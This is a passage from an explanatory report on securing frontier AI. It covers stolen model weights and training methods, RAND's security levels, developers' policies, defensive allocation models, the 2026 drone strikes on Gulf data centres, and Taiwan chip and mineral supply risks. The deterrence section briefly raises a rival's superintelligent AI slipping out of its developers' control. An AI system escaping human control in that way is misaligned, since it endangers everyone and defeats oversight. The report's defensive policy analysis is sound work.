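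The length of the lead depends on how fast the thief's *effective compute* grows, meaning its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year and that methods become about three times as efficient, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold. A rival growing at that rate closes a fifteenfold gap in a year. If export controls hold its compute growth to twofold a year, its effective compute grows only sixfold, and closing the gap takes about 18 months (ln 15 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.5 years). Chip controls therefore make stolen weights useful for longer and give a rival more reason to steal them, but they also leave it fewer chips to run them on.

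Stolen methods improve every later training run. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a rival that steals methods six months ahead of its own multiplies its effective compute by √g. That multiplier is about 1.7 if efficiency triples each year and 2.4 if it grows sixfold. A rival with 100,000 chips could then train as though it had 170,000 to 240,000.

These growth rates are uncertain. For the threefold rate, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025). It also matches the eight-month halving time for language models between 2012 and 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning. The sixfold rate is an assumption that allows for faster progress. *The Closing Window* cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year, which would make six months of methods worth a factor of 7.7. But all these rates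 include published progress, which rivals can use without stealing it. If developers had published half of those six months' progress anyway, the secret half would multiply compute by only 1.3 at the threefold rate (3^(3/12)).

The two kinds of theft are easier to compare in months of progress. For a rival whose effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a multiplier of 1.7 is worth about two and a half months. If its compute only doubles each year, the same methods are worth nearly four months.

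| | Stolen weights | Six months of stolen methods |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before any benefit | Enough chips to run the model | Chips, data, engineers and a new training run |
| Advance at first use, if the victim leads by 12 months | Up to 12 months | About 2.5 months |
| Advance a year later | None, unless the thief built on the model | Between none and about 2.5 months |
| When the victim releases a better model | The thief must steal again | The methods may still apply |

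A thief keeps the head start from stolen methods if its researchers use the time they save to develop further ones. If they would have found the same methods within six months and do nothing else in the meantime, the advantage disappears. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief that learned the technique before its publication would not have gained a new model to run, but could have made every later language model it trained much more usable.

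### Which to guard first

One argument for starting with weights is that almost anyone can use them, whereas a training method is useless to a group that cannot train or fine-tune models. Weights are also easier to protect. A developer can store them only on servers, not laptops, which RAND expected of companies at the second of its five security levels. Because weights are large files, they are also slow to steal if a developer limits how fast data can leave its systems, as Anthropic described doing in a May 2025 report on its security. At one megabit a second, a 2.8-terabyte file would take almost nine months to leave, but a page of notes on a training method would take a fraction of a second.

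Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a practical reason for this order. Weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, so a developer that wants to protect its algorithmic secrets has to secure its weights and then add further measures.

The argument for prioritising algorithmic secrets is that they let a rival build leading models, not just use one. A state with plenty of chips and engineers can apply a good method to several generations of models, while any particular model is soon out of date. Small groups could benefit too, because fine-tuning and prompting techniques take few resources to apply and could help them get more out of a model they had downloaded legally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek's success on limited compute, which is evidence that methods are valuable. However, DeepSeek developed many of its own methods, so its success doesn't show that theft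 is an easy way to get them.

Secrets may leak through people whatever a developer does. In May 2025, RAND held a workshop on protecting algorithmic secrets with 20 experts, who repeatedly named intelligence gathered from people as the most serious threat, including from employees who say too much in casual conversation or at conferences. They thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit some weaknesses, such as careless former employees and badly configured systems. Several participants said that even an idea as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

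Delaying a leak may be worthwhile even if it is certain to happen eventually. If competitors would discover a method on their own in eight months, keeping it secret for six of those months preserves most of its value. The main way to delay leaks is compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the information their work requires. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 63 percent if 1,000 people know the secret and 5 percent if 50 do. This calculation assumes that people leak independently and does not cover a spy who seeks out the most sensitive projects, but it shows how much the risk depends on the number of people who know.

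It seems reasonable for most developers to secure weights to a high level first and protect secrets with cheaper measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a company that might aim for the fourth security level for its weights but only the second for its secrets. The case for putting secrets first is strongest when the main adversary is a state that already has the chips and staff to train its own models.

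### Five levels of security

The five levels come from RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, written with Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of that report, the researchers identified 38 distinct ways of stealing weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They then defined each level by the strongest attacker it should stop.

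| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies | 100 specialists for a year, up to $10 million |
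| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists for several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from the third level to the fourth matters most for competition between states. RAND thought the top cyber powers could each mount more than 100 operations of the fourth kind in a year, and a developer at the third level is exposed to them. RAND was less confident about the fifth level. It defined the first four levels as ones where a company can "likely" stop the attackers in question, while a company at the fifth could only "plausibly" claim to.

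The levels describe results, and RAND's lists of measures are examples of how to achieve them. Companies can therefore reach the same level in different ways, but outsiders cannot use a checklist to verify that a company has reached it. Other researchers have since begun to turn the highest level into detailed requirements for data centres, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade security for algorithmic secrets by the same five classes of attacker. They consider the first two levels ordinary good practice. The third adds monitoring for insider threats, formal classification of documents and a ban on personal devices for research. The fourth and fifth may need government help, for example to vet staff, and some of the buildings could take years to construct.

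### What developers say about their own security

Developers' policies contain more about the security a future model should have than about the level a company has reached. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic described its measures, which included requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, as protection against thieves who do not work for a state. Anthropic called this standard AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but that is a level on its own scale and does not imply that it claims to have reached RAND's third level.

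Anthropic's policy originally committed it to stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft, if a model passed a certain capability threshold. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to fund ambitious research into stopping the best-equipped attackers. It thinks developers would probably need security close to RAND's fourth level for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or automate the work of Anthropic's own researchers. But it does not commit to reaching that level unilaterally, because it thinks that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI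 development.

Google organises its recommendations by type of danger. It defines a "level 2+", which is RAND's second security level plus protection against insiders and well-funded criminals.

| What the model can do | Level Google recommends | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The groups it would help most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
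| Help with serious cyberattacks | 2+ | Automated defence can limit the harm, and stricter security slows innovation |
| Substantially speed up AI research | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, though the weights are only part of the system |
| Fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams | 4 | A thief with enough compute could advance very quickly |

The reasoning about weapons has a gap, because a skilled group could steal the weights and then sell or publish them, giving them to groups that Google considers less able to steal them. The recommendation about cyberattacks also involves a trade-off, since Google acknowledges that well-equipped states might want such a model.

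Google says that its security may often exceed these minimums, but outsiders have little way to check. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, welcomes level 2+ but criticises Google's reliance on its own judgement. Practice across the industry also appears uneven. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, mentions that researchers at AI companies still sometimes keep weights on their laptops. Allowing this falls short of one of RAND's benchmarks for level 2.

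### How experts ranked the work

Gekker and colleagues, most of them at Irregular and RAND, tried to rank all the work that might improve AI security. They held preliminary interviews with five of the 30 experts they invited and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added projects at a workshop and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much work each project would take, and the researchers counted public efforts already under way.

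Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given participants. One rating of 5 therefore counts as much as ten ratings of 4. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
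| Government intelligence for AI companies about threats to them | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Frameworks for controlling what AI agents can access | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing, which protects weights and code while chips are using them | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Methods for auditing AI companies' security | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for storing and using weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Specifications for expert teams that test security by attacking it | 18.00 | 1.27 |
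| Public collection of security guides and tools | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The deterrence strategy ranked first for importance, although one chapter heading in the paper labels it tenth. Under this strategy, the US government would decide in advance how to respond to the theft of weights, for example with sanctions, and publish enough of its plan to discourage attackers. The strategy did much worse on cost-effectiveness. The public collection of guides ranked first on that measure but scored very low for importance.

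Most of the difference comes from the formula's denominator, which reflects effort and existing work. Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives a denominator of about 4 for the collection of guides, 260 for deterrence and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. The denominator therefore varies by a factor of several hundred across these projects, while importance varies by a factor of about five. So the cost-effectiveness ranking mainly reflects how easy a project would be and how few people are already working on it. It suits a small organisation looking for a useful project, but a government that followed it would neglect the hardest problems.

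The "+1" divides the value of a goal equally among the projects pursuing it. If four teams are working on something, a fifth team gets credit for 20% of the benefit. That may be fair for writing guides, but it undervalues the fifth team if the other four are unlikely to succeed.

A change in one rating could also have cost deterrence its first place. Participants could skip questions, and the converted ratings are whole numbers, so an average of 46.89 is possible with nine ratings but not with any other number up to fourteen. Those nine must be four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. If one of the 5s had been a 4, deterrence would have scored 36.89 and ranked seventh. Its ratings average 4.0 on the original scale, where confidential computing scored about 4.4. The study is therefore decent evidence that these experts considered deterrence among the most important projects, but not that it matters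 more than the others near the top.

Two of the projects in the table would protect weights with special hardware. None of the 18 final priorities deals only with algorithmic secrets. Perhaps the closest is government background checks for people with sensitive jobs at AI companies, which ranked eleventh for cost-effectiveness. This may be because secrets that people carry in their heads are hard to protect with technology.

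Gekker and colleagues declare substantial conflicts of interest. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of the three are founders who own shares in the company. They acknowledge that several recommendations, including standards for security testing, audits and public investment in security, could enlarge Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, whose tools for monitoring AI agents match some of the proposals. RAND told independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to check whether the method or the conclusions favoured the companies.

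These interests give more reason to doubt the high scores for audits and security testing than the score for deterrence, which is a task for the government. Outside experts supplied the ratings, but they were few and were found through professional networks, so they could easily have shared assumptions.

### When protection is not worth its price

A developer gains nothing by guarding a model's weights against theft after publishing them. It still has reason to protect the copy it runs for customers, which an intruder could alter, and new models before their release. It may also want to keep its training methods secret, so for a company that publishes all its models, these methods can be the top security priority.

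Strict security is also of little use if people can download an equally capable model elsewhere or steal one from a less protected company. Google therefore allows itself to apply less security than it recommends when comparable models are no better protected. This makes sense for any single company, but if every company follows the same rule, each can point to the others and none has to improve. Google says its recommendations will be effective only if the whole field adopts them. For the same reason, how long a secret model is worth expensive protection depends on how far open-weight models lag behind it.

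Google also accepts releasing weights openly if the benefits outweigh the risks. A government that wants other countries to build on its companies' models might take the same view, even though rivals would get the models too.

Protecting secrets would also slow research. At the fourth security level for secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban wireless internet where people do sensitive work, restrict foreign travel and allow remote work only from approved places. At the fifth, staff could not work remotely on secret methods at all and might have to live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups, a particular problem in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas. The experts at the 2025 workshop mostly agreed that these measures would be costly, but disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it.

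A rough calculation shows how much a security measure must reduce the risk of theft to justify slowing research. If the measure slows research by 10 percent, the developer loses 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose a theft would give a rival six months' worth of the developer's progress. The measure is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points a year (1.2 ÷ 6). The threshold should be even higher, because slower research reduces the developer's lead over all its competitors, including those that would never have stolen anything. But if the thief could use the model to build weapons, the harm would go far beyond the developer's lost lead, and a much smaller reduction in the chance of theft could justify the delay.

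## Dividing protection among a country's own assets

A developer deciding how well to guard one model has a simpler problem than its government, which also has to consider data centres, electricity, chips from Taiwan and minerals from China. A government that restricts a rival's chips chooses where to apply pressure and can succeed by controlling one stage of the supply chain well, but when it protects its own assets, the attacker chooses the target, usually after seeing which ones are guarded. The government therefore has to divide its effort so that even the attacker's best choice does limited harm.

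### Letting the attacker move second

*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) describes a defender-attacker-defender model, which has three moves. The defender first spends a limited budget on protection. The attacker sees how the defender has spent it and chooses the most damaging strike its own limited means allow. The defender then runs what is left as well as possible, for example by sending electricity over other lines. For each possible defence, a computer finds the strike that would cause the greatest loss even after the defender adapts. It then selects the defence that makes this loss smallest.

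The method was tested on a hypothetical electricity grid with 69 power lines, of which the attacker could cut four and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack left customers short of power at a cost of $915,023 an hour. The best defence protected only two of the four lines cut in that attack, and reduced the cost of the worst attack to $421,028 an hour. The attacker then cut four other lines and ignored the two left exposed. The more obvious plan, protecting all four original lines and then using the remaining protection as well as possible, reduced the cost only to $538,192.

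Ranked lists of assets can mislead for a similar reason. The US Army ranks what it defends by how essential each asset is, how vulnerable, how hard to restore and how likely to be attacked. These criteria are reasonable, but using a ranked list means assuming that a defender with more money should keep its first choices and add the next one. Brown and colleagues give the example of a town that stations its only bomb-disposal truck in the centre. With two trucks, it would do better to station them in two other places.

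Engineers often consider a system safe if it can survive the failure of any one part. That standard works well for accidents, but an attacker can destroy several parts at once and will choose the most damaging combination. In a model of part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, destroying two components stopped all oil output. After the defender protected a connected core of the network, an attacker had to destroy at least seven other components to cut output by half.

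The method assumes that the attacker knows the system perfectly and wants to do as much damage as possible. Few attackers do, but the assumption is cautious because a less informed attacker cannot do more harm than the model predicts. A defender who does not know the attacker's strength can repeat the calculation for a range of strengths.

Hiding some defences can help a great deal. In a study of the border near Yuma, Arizona, Brown and colleagues estimated the chance of detecting someone crossing at 4 percent without improvements and 11 percent with the largest set of visible improvements. They estimated that one hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks would raise it to 60 percent. They place little weight on the exact percentages, and expect people crossing the border to learn about the hidden measures eventually.

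### How to divide ten units of protection

Suppose a country has three assets, A, B and C, worth 100, 60 and 30, and ten units of protection to divide among them. If an asset worth V has d units of protection, the expected loss from an attack on it is

loss = V × e^(−0.2d).

The factor e^(−0.2d) is the chance that the attack succeeds. It falls by 18 percent with each unit of d and halves every 3.5 units. The attacker can strike once and picks the asset with the largest expected loss.

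| Units on A, B and C | Loss if A is attacked | Loss if B is attacked | Loss if C is attacked | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 14 | 60 | 30 | B: 60 |
| 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 51 | 31 | 15 | A: 51 |
| 6.2, 3.6, 0.2 | 29 | 29 | 29 | Any: 29 |

If the defender puts all its protection on the most valuable asset, the attacker goes to the next one. Equal shares waste protection on C, which was never the best target. While one asset offers the attacker more than the others, the defender gains by moving protection to it, so the best division leaves all three equally attractive. The first 2.6 units should go to A, to bring its expected loss down to B's 60. A and B should then share the next 6.9 units equally, until both are down to C's 30. Only the last half unit should be shared with C. A defender with nine units should leave C unprotected, even though its loss would be serious.

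The best division changes if the attacker knows more than the defender about what the assets are worth. Suppose C is worth either 10 or 50, with equal chances, and only the attacker knows which. Its average value is still 30, but with the division above the defender would lose 29 if C is worth 10 and 48 if it is worth 50. If the defender plans as though C were worth 50, it should give the three assets about 5.3, 2.8 and 1.9 units, and it loses 34 in both cases. This is a smaller loss on average as long as the chance of the high value is above about 28 percent. If the attacker is as uncertain as the defender, it also has to use the average value, and the original division is still best.

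An attacker that can strike two different assets doubles the expected loss to 58, but the best division stays the same if the losses add up. They don't add up if the assets back each other up. Suppose that losing either B or C alone causes no loss, but losing both causes a loss of 90. Against a single strike, the defender should put all ten units on A, leaving an expected loss of 14. Against two strikes, that division would leave B and C unprotected, and the attacker would destroy both. The defender should instead put about 5.3 units on A and 4.7 on either B or C, which leaves an expected loss of 35. Protecting one of B and C is enough because the attacker has to destroy both to cause the loss of 90.

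### Hardening, spare capacity, dispersal and deterrence

The units in the example represent hardening, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, while spare capacity reduces the harm done by a successful attack. A backup that halves the loss of A is worth as much as 3.5 units of hardening, so the defender should buy it if it costs less than that. Brown and colleagues find that hardening infrastructure can be expensive, while a few alternative routes in a supply chain may cost very little. Companies often lack these alternatives because they have removed every spare link to save money, so an attack on any remaining link breaks the chain. They have little incentive to add spare links, since much of the loss would fall on other people, and Brown and colleagues suggest subsidies, tax changes or regulation.

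Dispersal divides one large target into several small ones. If the defender splits A into five sites worth 20 each, the best use of its ten units leaves an expected loss of about 19 instead of 29. But dispersal makes theft easier if each site holds a complete copy of what the thief wants. If a thief has an independent 5 percent chance of stealing model weights from each of five sites, the chance of at least one theft is 23 percent.

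In deterrence, the defender tries to dissuade an attacker by threatening losses greater than the gains from the attack. This needs no protection at the site, but the defender has to be able to identify the attacker and carry out the threat.

| Asset | Hardening | Spare capacity | Dispersal | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Effective, since few people need the file | Helps against sabotage, not theft | Gives thieves more copies to try for | Requires tracing the thief |
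| Algorithmic secrets | Limited, since researchers must know them | No help against theft | Useful if each team knows only part | Requires tracing the leak |
| Data centres | Expensive for a large campus | Good for online services, harder for training | Useful if sites have separate power | Weak once a war has begun |
| Chip factories in Taiwan | Mostly up to Taiwan | Takes years to build | New factories share the same suppliers | Most important in the short run |
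| Imported minerals | Not applicable | Stockpiles | More countries to buy from | Threats of trade retaliation |

An attacker may also have several ways to reach a single asset, such as model weights or secrets. A thief can break into a developer's servers, recruit an employee or go through a supplier. If these routes have a 5, 30 and 10 percent chance of success, further work on the servers achieves nothing until the developer has dealt with the risk from employees. A government faces the same problem with companies. If three of them have equally good models and one is much easier to steal from, a foreign intelligence service will target that one, so public money for security should go there first. A government can use RAND's five security levels to compare companies on one scale.

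### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. AWS confirmed the damage to all three (Fortune, 2026). According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, these were the first physical attacks on public cloud infrastructure. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the UAE data centres, because Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and the Revolutionary Guard told state media that it wanted to learn what role such sites played in supporting enemy forces.

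AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that can take over from one another after an accident such as a fire or power cut. If each of three zones had an independent 1 percent chance of being out of action on a given day, at least two would be out on about one day in 3,400. But an attacker can target several zones at once, and the drones hit two of the three UAE zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that this caused customers' standard recovery plans to fail.

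Adapting after the attack worked better. AWS told customers to move their work to other regions, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most customers in Bahrain did so before damage to a second zone in April shut down the whole region. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, so customers without a copy elsewhere lost that data permanently. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes the company's description of the original damage, which included broken power supplies and water damage from putting out fires.

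These sites ran banking apps and business software, so the strikes provide little direct evidence about AI training. A bank can restart its software in another country within days or weeks, but a developer that loses a very large training cluster may find no other cluster of that size free. AI sites are also bigger and more expensive targets. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article, puts the cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt and reports that Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the UAE during the war. If defences had stopped 99 percent, at least 28 would still have got through.

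The UAE is building an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, originally planned as a single 26-square-kilometre site with 5 gigawatts of capacity. Four unnamed people familiar with the project told Reuters that it will now probably become a network of data centres across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, also citing unnamed sources, lists other measures under consideration, including interceptors, blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and underground sites for the most sensitive data. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says that work is progressing as planned and that it reviews the details continuously.

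If ten sites of equal size replaced the campus, the country would lose a tenth as much computing power in a successful attack on one of them. But each site would need its own air defences, and a single training run would be harder to spread across them. The sites would also need separate power supplies, because an attack on a shared substation could shut down all ten. The dispersal of German aircraft factories during the Second World War had a similar weakness, since it made the industry more dependent on railways.

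RUSI thinks that Iran probably did not know whether the American or Israeli armed forces used the data centres it hit. Iran may have wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, hurt American companies, or disrupt daily life. Such an attacker may not choose the asset that the defender values most. The defender can still plan using the values it places on its own assets, because in the ten-unit example the expected loss from any single strike is at most 29, whatever the attacker's reasons. But it has to know what its assets are, and RUSI says that most governments do not know in detail which essential services depend on which cloud data centres.

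### Chip factories in Taiwan

A government outside Taiwan can do little to harden TSMC's factories, which make about 90 percent of leading-edge logic chips, but it can prepare for losing them. Installed chips would keep working, and IAPS cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15 percent. If all production of new chips stopped and 10 percent of the existing ones wore out each year, after two years American capacity would fall to 61 percent of today's world total and Chinese capacity to 12 percent. To catch up in that time, China would need to add capacity equal to 49 percent of today's total, more than three times what it has now, and its own factories could not come close to that at their present output.

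So the United States would at first keep its lead in computing power, but that power would stop growing. A country that is falling behind may prefer that nobody gets new chips if the alternative is that its rival gets most of them. Chip supply could therefore give China a reason to attack Taiwan or make it less reluctant to do so, although a decision about war would depend on much more than chips.

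Factories outside Taiwan are the obvious form of spare capacity, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making advanced AI chips in the United States to avoid the risks in Taiwan. Even moving 20 percent of world production out of Taiwan would triple the supply that survived a cut-off, from 10 percent to 30 percent of the present total, and that supply could go to the most important uses first. However, the new factories would still depend on ASML for their most advanced machines, so ASML would remain a single point of failure.

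Stockpiling finished chips is less attractive. Epoch AI puts the median time between a chip's release and its last use for a frontier model at 3.9 years, so a new chip stored for two years would lose about half of its useful life for that purpose. Until there are enough factories elsewhere, the main protection is to deter an attack on Taiwan, which is a task more for armed forces and diplomats than for technology policymakers.

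### Imported minerals

Minerals keep much better in storage than chips, and China's export restrictions have given buyers reason to stockpile them. China began restricting exports in 2023 and banned some sales to the United States after Washington tightened its chip controls in December 2024.

| Date | Chinese measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium, later also antimony and some graphite products | In force |
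| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of dual-use goods to American military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Controls on seven rare earth elements | In force; the pause applies to later additions |
| October 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths, some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

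China suspended the general ban and the October additions for a year in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions by only about two months. *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the rare earth extension, and *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026) explains which parts of the 2024 ban still apply. In *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (VOA, 2026), the analyst Bonnie Glaser points out that China has suspended restrictions aimed at the United States but kept its export control system. Because exporters still need licences, Chinese officials can slow shipments without announcing anything.

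China's export controls have had some effect. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) describes sharp rises in the price of gallium and a scramble for other suppliers after the first licensing rules took effect in August 2023. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cites estimates that China produced 99 percent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony. It also says the controls helped to make the United States back down in the trade war of 2025. If so, they have worked mainly as a bargaining tool. Higher prices and a diplomatic retreat do not show that the controls slowed American AI. Gallium is used in power electronics and radio components, and germanium in optical fibre, so a shortage would probably affect data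 centres' power supplies and networks before it affected the production of AI processors.

A stockpile has to last until new suppliers can take over. Tom's Hardware expected Western projects to take years to produce much. If they need three years, and manufacturers can manage on half their usual supply until then, a country needs to store one and a half years' normal consumption. The suspensions give companies a chance to buy that much, provided that Chinese officials grant the licences. Military suppliers cannot count on this because the ban on sales to American military users has stayed in force, so the case for public stockpiles or new refineries is stronger for them.

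Stockpiles would also help a government that wants to restrict access to chips. After the American rule on remote access in November 2026, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures. The United States can more easily keep such a rule in place if its manufacturers can do without Chinese gallium for a while.

### Deterrence through threatened sabotage

All of these measures assume that a country wants its assets to be as hard to attack as possible. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, instead depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. According to the paper, a state would have two reasons to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The rival might lose control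 of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control of it and gain a decisive military advantage. A threatened state could respond by sabotaging the project, either covertly or by openly attacking its data centres. If every major power expects such sabotage, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the leading AI powers' situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would respond to various steps, build AI data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because states threaten nuclear retaliation for an attack that is hard to miss, while under MAIM they threaten to attack before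 a rival finishes something that outsiders may not be able to see.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines how hard it is to judge a rival's progress in AI. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in Washington even though they were watching Chinese AI closely. Progress could also come too quickly for a government to notice and respond, or from many laboratories at once. Judging a rival's progress may require the same spying as stealing its research, so the rival has good reason to treat the monitoring as hostile.

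A country that stockpiles chips for a national cloud service may appear to be making a bid for superintelligence, while a real bid may go unnoticed. The stakes would make false alarms likely. Suppose a government thinks that attacking would do it a tenth as much harm as letting a rival achieve dominance. It should then attack whenever it believes the chance of a real bid is above 10 percent. But if it acts at just over 10 percent, and its estimates are accurate, nearly nine of every ten attacks will hit a harmless project. If each side knows that the other reasons this way, each has a motive to strike first.

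*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises another objection, that protection itself could be destabilising. The paper sees an advantage in MAIM because mutual threats would slow both sides down. But it warns that leading AI projects may become very hard to sabotage covertly as their security improves. States could then threaten only missile attacks, a situation the paper calls "dangerously unstable". Ordinary protection makes this outcome more likely. A developer that secures its computers against foreign intelligence services also makes covert sabotage harder, and a government that puts data centres underground makes them harder to hit and to inspect.

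In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of the proposal that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's AI project endangered their survival, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into a more stable form of deterrence. The first claim is plausible. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States did not act on the idea, so the example is better evidence that states consider such attacks than that their rivals can count on them.

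The Gulf strikes are weak evidence on either side. They show that a state will attack data centres and that a few drones can put them out of service for months. But Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop an AI project. The strikes also don't show whether a peacetime threat would persuade a government to hold back.

Some of the proposed measures would be useful even if the theory is wrong. Building large data centres away from cities would reduce civilian deaths in any war, and a direct line between governments could help clear up a false alarm. Deliberately leaving data centres open to sabotage is much harder to justify, because criminals and other states could exploit the same weaknesses.

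## Measuring whether restrictions work

Chip controls can keep many processors out of a country without holding back its AI models much, and they can hold back the models without achieving what the government imposing the controls wanted. A review therefore has to measure separately how much of the input the country lost, how far its capability fell behind, and whether this served the original aim.

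### Chips, capability and aims

The number of chips denied is the difference between what a rival has and what it would have had without the controls. Researchers can estimate what it has. Using customs and production data, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk added up the chips China bought, smuggled, made and rented, and got 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk writer started from the workloads of Chinese companies and reached nearly the same total. This writer already knew the first estimate and admitted to much guesswork, so the agreement only weakly confirms it.

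Chinese totals are hard to compare with these. According to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a Chinese figure of 1,882 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) counts simpler calculations than the standard ranking of supercomputers does. By the ranking's measure, it would be between 120 and 230 exaflops. If the simpler calculations use 16-bit numbers, 1,882 exaflops is the capacity of about 1.9 million H100s, near the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

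Nobody can observe how much computing power China would have had without the controls. American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies in 2025, according to an estimate cited by BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. China would therefore probably have had much less computing power than the United States even if Nvidia could have sold there freely. But Chinese companies might have invested more if they could have bought the chips they wanted. The gap in computing power between the two countries is larger than the amount the controls denied China, but it is hard to know by how much.

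Researchers usually express a gap in capability in months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two versions. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. If China is six months behind and its progress has just slowed to half the American pace, the backward-looking gap is still six months, but the forward-looking gap is already 12. Nearly all published estimates are backward-looking, because estimating the forward-looking gap requires a forecast. Published estimates are therefore slow to reflect a new restriction.

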